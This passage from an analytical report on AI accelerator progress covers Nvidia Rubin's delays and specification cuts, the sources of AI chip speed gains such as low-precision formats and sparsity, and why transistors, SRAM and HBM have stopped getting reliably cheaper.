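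The udn article, by contrast, cites unattributed industry talk that a bottleneck in HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, has delayed the ramp to large-volume production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027, and that the GB300 is still the main product. Nvidia has not confirmed this delay.

The two accounts can both be true. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion, so Rubin accounted for about 19% of it. In Blackwell's first quarter of production shipments, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell sales out of $35.6 billion, or 31%. Rubin's start was the fastest in dollars but slower than Blackwell's as a share of data-centre revenue, mostly because that revenue had tripled. Observer (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its profit margin to fall in the current quarter as Rubin shipments grow, so the company is at least planning for more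 of them. The next results should show which account is closer. If Rubin revenue hardly rises, the report of a delay was probably right.

Nvidia had to give up some of the speed it had promised for Rubin. It raised its target for memory bandwidth from 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026. In early September 2026 it lowered the figure to 19.2 without announcing the change, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. It also lowered the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. Both lower figures are on Nvidia's own product page, and ServerNews, citing the American site ServeTheHome, describes them as the final specification.

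The memory figure follows from how fast each connection runs. Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4 with 2,048 data connections each, and there are eight bits in a byte, so

8 stacks × 2,048 connections × 9.375 billion bits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 19.2 terabytes per second

Reaching 22 terabytes per second would have required about 10.75 billion bits per second on every memory connection. The HBM4 standard requires only 8 billion, which would give 16.4 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis had expected the first Rubin chips to reach about 20 terabytes per second because of the memory makers' difficulties. Nvidia hasn't given a reason for either cut. Hardwareluxx cites an analyst who attributes the slower links to signals that were not clean enough at the planned frequency.

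The rack has 13% less memory bandwidth than Nvidia promised in January, though still 48% more than Nvidia first promised and 2.4 times as much as Blackwell. For the eight-GPU board, the cut is 26%. The rack's arithmetic speed hasn't changed, so operations per dollar wouldn't reflect the downgrade. But the lower bandwidth could slow tasks limited by memory by up to 13%, and running large models is often such a task.

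### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia's plan for 2027 was much more ambitious than its earlier refreshes. According to Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, each Rubin Ultra package would have 1 terabyte of memory and four compute dies instead of Rubin's two. A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 packages instead of 72, so one rack would have four times as many compute dies.

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) suggests that the cause was warping during manufacturing, because the package is so large. Warping of even a few thousandths of a millimetre can stop a die from making full contact with the connections beneath it. This explanation is a suspicion, as SemiAnalysis gave no reason and Nvidia didn't comment.

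SemiAnalysis reported on 6 July that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because its midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack, was too hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* adds that Nvidia had a fallback, two of its current racks joined together, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to the layout and the work of running it.

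Nvidia told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact," without saying whether Kyber was late. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that Huang didn't address the delay either when he promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines in mid-July. In November Kress said again that the roadmap was on track. Nvidia could say this in good faith even if SemiAnalysis is right, because it would still release a Rubin Ultra in 2027, though with two dies and in the current rack.

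Many outlets carried these stories, but the reports of the cancelled package and the delayed rack both came from one firm. The Information is a second source for the memory problems. It reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. That would be a fifth of the original plan and less than the 288 gigabytes of an ordinary Rubin. The reason is the shortage of HBM, and testing such a version doesn't commit Nvidia to selling it.

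A later announcement by Nvidia fits SemiAnalysis's account. In November 2026 the company presented Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing due in 2028. *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) suggests that the chip may have four dies, because it has more than 50,000 cores and an ordinary Rubin has 28,672. If so, Nvidia still expects to sell a four-die package, but a year later than it had planned for Rubin Ultra.

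If all the reports are correct, the 2027 refresh will have two dies per package and 72 packages per rack, the same as Rubin. Any gain in speed would then have to come from the dies themselves or their memory. The lack of extra dies would make little difference to the number of operations a dollar buys, because four dies cost roughly twice as much to make as two. But buyers would miss out on having many more dies work closely together, which is valuable for running very large models.

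A delay to Feynman would matter more than a delay to Rubin would have. Nvidia plans to change the architecture, the process node and the memory at once, and programmers will have to rewrite their kernels. For Rubin, Nvidia could reuse most of the previous architecture and much of the rack, so Rubin's arrival on time is only modest evidence that Feynman will be on time too.

### How a steady trend can look like a stall

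Even if every chip arrives on time, buyers see progress in steps. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and doubles price-performance, which is an underlying trend of 41% a year. The next table compares this trend with the best chip on sale, first without refreshes and then with a refresh that adds 20% halfway through each generation.

| Year | Steady trend | Generations only | Generations and refreshes |
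|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

If chips improve only when a new generation arrives, growth alternates between zero and 100% a year. Anyone looking at a single year would think that progress had stopped (year 1) or sped up sharply (year 2). Progress followed much the same pattern when it stayed flat in 2023 and 2024 and then jumped with Blackwell.

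Measuring over three years instead of one still leaves a wide range of growth rates. Between years 1 and 4 the best chip improves fourfold, or 59% a year, but between years 2 and 5 it only doubles, or 26% a year. Refreshes narrow the range to between 34% and 49% because they deliver part of each gain earlier. The long-run rate stays at 41%, so a yearly schedule doesn't by itself mean faster progress. Even the narrower range is about as wide as the gap between Epoch AI's older estimate of 33% a year and its newer one of 49%, which rests on three years of data.

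Buyers take several quarters to switch to a new chip, so purchases change more gradually than the table suggests. Chips also improve after release as their software matures, and Ibarra and colleagues expect this to widen Rubin's lead over Blackwell.

In the same example, if the generation due in year 4 arrives in year 5, buyers wait three years for a doubling instead of two. If later generations then come every two years again, progress stays one year behind schedule but is as fast as before. If every later generation also takes three years, growth falls from 41% to 26% a year, and a decade at that pace brings buyers about a tenfold gain instead of a 32-fold one. During the first three-year wait, buyers can't tell a single delay from a lasting slowdown.

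If Rubin Ultra were weak, AI chips would probably improve little in 2027, but forecasters could infer little about the trend from that alone. Even if Feynman slipped to 2029, the three-year gap after Rubin would only match the one between the V100 and the A100, and Nvidia released the H100 two years after the A100.

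## Which design changes made AI chips faster, and can they be repeated?

Smaller transistors directly account for only a small part of the speed AI chips have gained since 2012. Most of the gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, special instructions for matrix multiplication, more silicon in each chip and more power. Some of these changes can add little more speed, and others make a chip faster without making it more efficient.

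### Dally's thousandfold gain

The best-known breakdown comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) compared the H100 with the K20X, a Nvidia chip from 2012. The K20X did 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 does 4,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Dally split the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

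Over that period, Nvidia switched from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and added instructions that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. Its manufacturer moved from the 28 nm process node to 5 nm. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero.

A factor of 2.5 in ten years is less than 10% a year. Smaller transistors probably contributed more than that, because designers needed the extra ones to build the matrix units. The split between the other factors also depends partly on how they are counted. The trade publication The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain into 4 for precision, 100 for architecture and 2.5 for manufacturing and clock speed. Its 4 for precision counts only the drop from 32 bits to 8. Dally's 16 is the square of that, and roughly matches how much a multiplier circuit shrinks when the number of bits drops that far.

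The total includes a doubling for sparsity, which few programs used. Without it, the H100 does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the gain is about 500-fold, which is still 86% a year.

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200 and calculated a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. He raised the factor for number formats to 32, since the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and the factor for manufacturing to 3. He added a factor of 2 for die size because the B200 has two dies. Dally put the gain in energy efficiency at only 1,250-fold, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the earliest chip in the comparison.

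All of these are peak speeds. For real programs, Dally cited results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first MLPerf entry, but better software alone had sped up the A100 by as much as 2.5 times. If both maxima come from the same task, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with the improved software. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times as high, so most of the gain in peak speed would have carried over to training.

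### Why shorter numbers are faster

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to a quarter. In Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process, a 32-bit whole-number multiplier takes up 3,495 square micrometres and an 8-bit one takes up 282, about a twelfth as much. Adders shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, from 137 to 36 square micrometres.

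Chips usually gain less than these figures imply. The H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, not four times as many, because its wires and on-chip memory carry the same number of bits per clock cycle and so can deliver only twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The chip also adds up the products at higher precision, so the circuits that do the adding shrink less.

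Using fewer bits per number also speeds up tasks limited by off-chip memory. A model that fills 100 gigabytes at 16 bits per number fills 50 at 8, and the memory delivers twice as many numbers per second.

These gains show up in real work whenever a model tolerates the rounding, but they can't continue for long. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, which can represent only two values. Even if both halvings worked and each doubled speed as usual, chips would be only four times faster.

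Better formats can also get more accuracy out of the same number of bits. Dally favours storing each number as its logarithm, which cuts the worst rounding error of a 4-bit format from 33% to 9%. Multiplying then only requires adding the logarithms, although adding the results becomes harder. This could make 4 bits usable for more tasks, but it doesn't remove the limit on how far the number of bits can be cut.

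### What 4-bit training loses

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, the chip divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and scales each block so that its largest number becomes 6. If the largest number is 12, the chip halves every number in the block, so 4.6 becomes 2.3, rounds to 2 and comes back as 4. A 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Each block also stores its scale in 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number.

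Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference. Training makes many small corrections to a model, and rounding errors in the same direction can build up. One remedy is to round at random, so that 2.3 becomes 2 seven times out of ten and 3 the other three times, which gives 2.3 on average.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers used this and other techniques to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. They also trained it at 8 bits for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on two coding tests, by 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points,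 but the researchers suspected these gaps were partly noise.

However, the researchers kept 16% of the linear layers, where most of the matrix multiplication happens, at 16 bits. They also kept attention, the step in which a model weighs tokens against one another, at a higher precision than 4 bits. When they used 4 bits for every linear layer, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of continuing to fall.

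A year of further work narrowed the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was within 1.2% of 16-bit training for the model with 8 billion parameters and within 0.81% for the one with 30 billion. Nvidia's 2025 method left gaps that were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger. But the last 15% of each network still had to stay at 16 bits. When every layer used 4 bits, the smaller model diverged after about 300 billion tokens.

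Agrusa and colleagues suspect that 4-bit numbers can't represent what those layers need, in which case better rounding won't help. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short experiment can't show that training would work at 3 bits or 2. Nvidia, which sells 4-bit hardware, employs many of the researchers behind both studies, but they reported the failures as well as the successes.

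The layers left at 16 bits also limit how much time 4-bit arithmetic saves. Suppose they account for 15% of the operations and everything runs at peak speed. The GB200 is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so the whole computation takes

0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.36

of the time that 16-bit training would take, and training runs 2.8 times as fast. On Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is 8.75 times as fast, but the same sum gives a speed-up of only 4.0. Doing everything at 8 bits on Rubin would give 4.4, so the mixture of 4 and 16 bits would actually be slower. Developers can avoid this by keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits, an option Nvidia's researchers also suggest. The speed-up would then be 7.6.

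### Rubin's 3-bit weights

Rubin also has a format that goes below 4 bits, but only for storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. As Ibarra and colleagues explain, the format uses a lookup table:

1. Software divides the weights into blocks of 8 by 64, or 512 weights.
2. For each block it picks eight values that suit those weights and stores them in a table, using 8 bits for each value.
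3. It replaces every weight with a 3-bit index, which is enough to pick one of the eight entries.
4. During a multiplication, the chip reads the index, looks up the value and multiplies at 8-bit precision.

The table takes up 64 bits and serves 512 weights, so the total is

3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits per weight

The eight values needn't be evenly spaced, so if most weights in a block are close to zero, software can put most of the table's entries there. But all 512 weights share one table, whereas NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16 numbers. Whether the result is accurate enough depends on how well software chooses the tables.

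Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes in this format, compared with about 1,488 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that needs 4.25 bits per weight. At the smaller size, its weights would fit in the memory of four Rubin chips instead of six. When reading the weights is the bottleneck, the chips could produce text up to 1.36 times as fast as with MXFP4.

Rubin's 3-bit format saves memory but doesn't speed up arithmetic, because the multiplication runs at 8 bits, at half the speed of Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic. The format is also poorly suited to training, which has to multiply by the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, because it doesn't support that operation. It therefore can't serve as the next general halving of precision.

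### How matrix instructions cut overhead

Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for these steps at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy for that instruction goes on overhead. The overhead is even larger on general-purpose processors. Dally's figure for an instruction that adds two 16-bit whole numbers is 250 picojoules, and the addition itself uses only 0.03 picojoules of that.

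Nvidia reduced the share of energy that goes to overhead by making each instruction do more arithmetic. Its 8-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and still only 30 for overhead, so overhead is 16% of the total. Any program that mostly multiplies matrices, as AI models do, benefits from this change.

This source of improvement is also nearly used up. If engineers removed all the remaining overhead, chips could do only 19% more arithmetic with the same energy (190 ÷ 160). Dally's energy figures are approximate and come from an old manufacturing process, but reducing overhead further cannot produce another factor of 12.5.

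Nvidia can still make the matrix units wider, as it did for Rubin, but that takes more circuitry. As matrix units get faster, the chip also spends a larger share of its time on other operations. Attention, for example, requires many exponentials, which matrix units can't compute. According to Nvidia's architecture guide, each of Rubin's processing cores computes four times as many 16-bit exponentials per clock cycle as a core in the first Blackwell chips, so that this step can keep up with the matrix units.

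### Why sparsity went largely unused

Many of a trained model's weights are close to zero and contribute little. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's chips could skip some of these weights if developers set at least two of every four neighbouring weights to exactly zero. This fixed pattern lets the chip skip half the multiplications and finish in half the time. The factor of 2 in Dally's account comes from this technique.

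To use sparsity, developers had to prune the model and then retrain it. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) say programmers basically ignored the feature because forcing half the weights to zero reduced accuracy, especially at low precision. In response, AMD dropped sparsity for the shortest number formats in its MI355X to save space, and Nvidia raised the GB300's ordinary 4-bit speed by half while leaving its sparse speed unchanged.

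Nvidia has tried sparsity again with Rubin. Its specification sheet lists 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference with sparsity and 35,000 trillion without. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Rubin would skip only the zeros already in the data, preserving the model's accuracy. By July it was clear that the chip could also create zeros. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Rubin can keep two of every four attention scores while the model is running and discard the others. This doesn't require retraining, but it throws away information, and Nvidia had published no data on accuracy. Early Rubin results published by the cloud company CoreWeave didn't appear to use the feature, and 35,000 trillion is the fairer figure until programs do.

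### Bigger packages, more power and faster links

A lithography machine can print an area of only around 850 square millimetres in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware. This is called the reticle limit, and Nvidia's data-centre chips were already close to it by the time of the H100. For Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of nearly the maximum size with a link of 10 terabytes per second, so that programs can use them as a single GPU. This doubled both the speed and the silicon area, so speed per square millimetre didn't improve.

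Rubin again has two large dies, each around 800 square millimetres according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. But Nvidia moved the circuits for outside connections onto separate small dies, which SemiAnalysis says frees space on the large ones for computing. The package grew from 3.3 to 4 times the reticle limit, according to Notebookcheck. Some of Rubin's gain per large die therefore comes from the extra silicon beside it. Nvidia could add more dies, since the reticle limit applies to each die and not to the package, but each one would add to the cost. The reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra suggests that adding dies is also getting harder.

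Newer chips also draw more power. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. Chu and colleagues give 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell and up to 2,300 for Rubin, which also has a 1,800-watt setting. Rubin's higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Nvidia says that operators who run Rubin at more efficient settings can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget with little effect on performance. If power grew again by the same factor as from the H100 to Rubin, a chip would draw about 7,500 watts. Better cooling might make that possible, but a data centre with a fixed power supply could then run fewer chips.

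GPUs that share a model have to wait for one another's results, so faster links between them let programs use more of each chip's peak speed, though they don't raise that peak. The links carry 0.9 terabytes per second on the H100, 1.8 on Blackwell and 3 on Rubin. Blackwell also extended them from 8 GPUs to 72. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with its own rack almost seven times as fast as with the outside network, so it helps to fit a whole model into one rack. This kind of gain has no obvious limit, but the slower links in the final version of Rubin and the reported delay to the Kyber rack show how difficult it has become.

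### What remains from the A100 to Rubin

The same approach works for Nvidia's last four generations. The table shows how many times faster each chip is than the one before, excluding sparsity. The A100 and H100 each have one large die, and the GB200 and Rubin each have two.

| Peak speed | A100 to H100 | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest format | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 56 |
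| 8 bits | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 28 |
| 16 bits | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 16 bits, per large die | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Comparing chips only at 16-bit precision leaves less than a quarter of the 56-fold gain, and half of that came from the second die.

Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's speedup over the GB200 to three changes. Rubin has 1.4 times as many processing cores, its clock is 1.25 times as fast, and its matrix units are twice as wide for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Multiplied together, these give a 3.5-fold speedup for those numbers. Nvidia didn't widen the units for 16-bit numbers, so the speedup there should be about 1.75-fold, though Nvidia's published speed is slightly lower.

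Power can be separated out too. If the GB200 draws 1,200 watts, the middle of the Blackwell range, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 47% from the H100 to the GB200 and then fell by 17% with Rubin at full power. From the H100 to Rubin, the gain in the fastest format breaks down as

4.38 (format) × 2 (dies) × 1.64 (watts per die) × 1.23 (16-bit operations per watt) ≈ 17.7

Excluding the gains from number format, chip area and power, performance improved by only 23% in nearly four years, or about 6% a year. Rubin's 1,800-watt setting would raise this to at most 57%, and only if the chip kept its full speed.

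The apparent plateau depends heavily on the choice of 16 bits. At 8 bits, a format now common in training, Rubin does 2.7 times as many operations per watt as the H100, even at full power. That is an improvement of about 30% a year, and the step from the GB200 to Rubin was larger than the one before. Nvidia's platform guide lists 208 billion transistors for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, 1.6 times as many. 16-bit operations per transistor therefore stayed the same, while 8-bit operations per transistor more than doubled.

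So Nvidia's engineers still had ways to improve the chip. They put new circuitry where they expected customers to use it, and sometimes removed old circuitry. Tom's Hardware lists only 250 trillion operations per second for Rubin on 8-bit whole numbers, an eighth of the H100's speed. Giving more of the chip to short number formats helps only while there is other circuitry to replace, so it can't continue indefinitely.

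In early tests, Rubin ran models more efficiently than its peak arithmetic speed would suggest. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own for the GB300. Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as much at 200. Its peak 4-bit speed per watt is only 1.4 to 1.8 times the GB300's. Faster memory and links probably explain much of the difference. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, and nobody had independently verified its numbers. CoreWeave's own chart shows a tenfold gain, but over a GB200 running software from 2025.

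Nvidia's research suggests that AI chips can still become more efficient. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt reports Dally's view that engineers must invent and test new techniques for each processor, whereas an earlier generation could rely on the physics of smaller transistors. In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. His evidence includes a test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times The Next Platform's figure for the H100's generation. But the test chip covers only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that figure at a very low voltage, using 4-bit numbers of which half were zeros. Part of its advantage is also already in products, because NVFP4 uses the same method of giving each short run of numbers its own scale.

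## Why have transistors and memory stopped getting reliably cheaper?

Most of the design changes that made AI chips faster needed more transistors, and larger models needed more memory. For decades, transistors and memory both got cheaper with each process node. Now wafer prices rise at least as fast as the number of transistors on a wafer, so transistors no longer get cheaper, and a shortage has driven up the price of memory. Memory is the bigger problem for AI chips because it makes up around half of an accelerator's production cost, while the silicon that does the arithmetic makes up less than 15%.

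### What a transistor costs

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, and TSMC charges by the wafer. For the company that designs the chip,

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work × transistors per chip)

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large chips, each with 100 billion transistors. If 60% of the chips work, the customer gets 3.6 trillion working transistors at $5.56 per billion. On the next node, transistor density is 1.3 times as high and the wafer price is 1.4 times as high, so a chip of the same size has 130 billion transistors and the wafer costs $28,000. If 60% of the chips still work, a billion transistors cost $5.98, about 8% more (1.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.08). If only half work, each transistor costs 29% more than on the old node.

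When density doubled with each node, the same 1.4-fold rise in wafer price would have made transistors 30% cheaper.

### Transistor costs since the 28 nm node

The cost per transistor used to fall by 30% with each new node. Zvi Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in 2023 that this fall had "stalled at 28 nm", a node from about 2012, and that the cost had stayed flat since. Or-Bach had made the same claim in 2014, and he has an interest in it because he runs a company that develops an alternative to shrinking transistors. But the chip designer Marvell told its investors something similar in 2020. *Cost of transistors* explains that Marvell's figures show wafer prices growing faster than transistor density from the 20 nm node onwards. Flat transistors leaked too much current at that size, so manufacturers had to build them in three dimensions, which takes more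 steps.

The early evidence of rising costs was weak. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out in 2015 that every chart showing them came from one consultancy's report, which was based on a model. Intel said at the time that its costs were still on track, but it kept its wafer costs secret. Google and Marvell buy chips and know what they pay, so their charts are stronger evidence.

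Others think transistor costs are rising rather than flat. Shah's own chart showed a slight increase since 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that costs stayed roughly flat up to TSMC's N3E node and then rose sharply. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, though the A16 figure could plausibly fall anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures.

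### TSMC's density claims and wafer prices

TSMC publishes its density gains but not its prices, so every price in this table is an analyst's estimate or a rumour.

| Node | Volume production | Density gain TSMC claims | Unofficial price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 and N3E | Late 2022 and late 2023 | 1.6 to 1.7 times N5, logic only | $18,000–20,000 |
| N2 | Second half of 2025 | 1.15 times N3E | $30,000 |
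| A16 | Originally planned for late 2026 | Up to 1.1 times N2P | $45,000 |

The production dates, except the one for A16, come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. The claim for A16 comes from the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), which compares A16 with N2P, an improved version of N2. Miller (2026), in *TSMC Price Increases*, gives the price for 3 nm wafers, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* reports the rumours about N2 and A16.

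If these prices are right, a transistor costs about 37% more on N2 than on N3E, and about 36% more on A16 than on N2. That makes a transistor on A16 nearly 1.9 times as expensive as one on N3E, close to Bajarin's doubling. Bajarin may have used many of the same price estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Customers still get more power-efficient chips for their money. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* cites a power saving of 25% to 30% for N2 over N3E at the same speed. Bajarin argues that buyers of AI chips now care more about output per watt than about cost per transistor.

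Part of the price increase comes from equipment. N2 and A16 use transistors whose gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. At the last major transition, manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment, but these changes make much of it obsolete. Bajarin estimates that a factory producing 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 or A16, up from about $16 billion for N5.

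Such a factory makes 3 million wafers over five years at full output, so its cost per wafer rises from about $5,300 to $9,700. This increase of roughly $4,300 is only a sixth of the $26,000 gap between the rumoured price of an A16 wafer and that of a 3 nm wafer. Materials, extra processing steps, research and TSMC's profit must account for the rest.

TSMC can charge more partly because it has so little competition. At the start of 2026 it reportedly raised prices by 3% to 10%, and Wccftech reports that it warned customers to expect increases four years in a row. In July 2026 Nikkei Asia reported a further rise of 5% to 10% from the start of 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. TSMC didn't comment on the figures. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered will pay another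 10% to 15%, or around 25% more in total.

The 2027 price rise also covers nodes as old as 28 nm, so the difficulty of making smaller transistors can't explain all of it. Nikkei's sources blamed the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories.

### Why on-chip memory barely shrinks

On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, and density claims for logic, the circuits that calculate, leave it out. This memory consists of SRAM, which uses six transistors to store each bit. An SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on N3E, the same as on N5, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). On the original N3 node, the cell was only 5% smaller than on N5.

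Four of the six transistors in an SRAM cell hold the bit, and two connect it to the wires that read and write it. The connecting transistors have to be weak enough that reading doesn't flip the bit, but strong enough that writing can. No two transistors come out exactly alike, and the smaller they are, the more these differences matter. Below a certain size, too many cells lose their bit when read or can't be written. Andre Bonnardot of the chip company Arteris explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that engineers could keep shrinking logic by improving its transistors and rearranging its wiring, but that this didn't work for SRAM.

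Reports conflict on the size of N2's SRAM cells. Tom's Hardware gave it as 0.0175 square micrometres, which would be a 17% reduction. But Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes a memory block, presented later by TSMC, that still had cells of 0.021 square micrometres. The block was 10% denser because the circuits around the cells were smaller. Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence, which makes chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that SRAM density now improves by less than 15% per node, compared with 50% to 100% per node between 65 nm and 5 nm.

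WikiChip Fuse works out what this does to a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM:

| Node | Chip area | SRAM area | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 mm² | 45 mm² | 18% |
| N5 | 56 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 22% |
| N3 | 44 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 29% |

The whole chip is only 1.27 times as dense on N3 as on N5, so the N3 version costs more to make if the wafer price rises by more than 27%. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the chip would be only about 4.5 times as dense as on N5.

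Accelerators are already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so designers can't add area for SRAM. They have to take it from the arithmetic units or let the chip fetch more numbers from the slower HBM. They can also make the SRAM as a separate chip on an older, cheaper node and stack it on the processor, though packaging costs and heat restrict this to expensive products such as AI accelerators. AI programs also use memory in a predictable order, so software can schedule transfers in advance and need less SRAM.

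SRAM may also still improve. The Belgian research institute Imec has presented designs for a node beyond 2 nm that are about twice as dense as the 2022 cells, but a laboratory design is far from mass production.

### The growing research effort behind Moore's law

Even when chip makers doubled density on schedule, it took them more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that density grew at a steady 35% a year, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

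The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues got a factor of 8 when they weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, and a factor of 347 for Intel alone. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth exaggerates the trend. If growth in transistor density had slowed by 2014, as Hennessy and Patterson found for Intel's processors, research productivity fell by even more than these estimates.

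Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is unsurprising. Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it is odd to expect the same number of researchers to achieve it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that steady exponential growth is normal, but it doesn't change the cost of the next doubling, which chip makers have to recover from the wafers they sell.

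Their research budgets can therefore keep growing only if sales do. AI currently provides those sales, and Bajarin thinks progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically or paused without them. But spending more doesn't guarantee faster progress. Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in January 2026 that improvements in density, power and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl" in the middle of the industry's biggest boom (*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*).

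### How HBM works and why it lags behind arithmetic

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. The manufacturer thins the DRAM dies, stacks up to 16 of them and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. A base die at the bottom passes data to the processor. HBM4, the version in Rubin, has twice as many data connections per stack as its predecessor, according to Introl.

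A better node fits more arithmetic circuits into the same die but doesn't lengthen the die's edges, and the HBM stacks have to sit right beside them. The stacks fit along only two of the four sides, according to Wing's *The Memory Triopoly*, an investor's analysis. More bandwidth therefore has to come mostly from packing the connections more tightly or running them faster, and the memory makers struggled to run them faster for Rubin.

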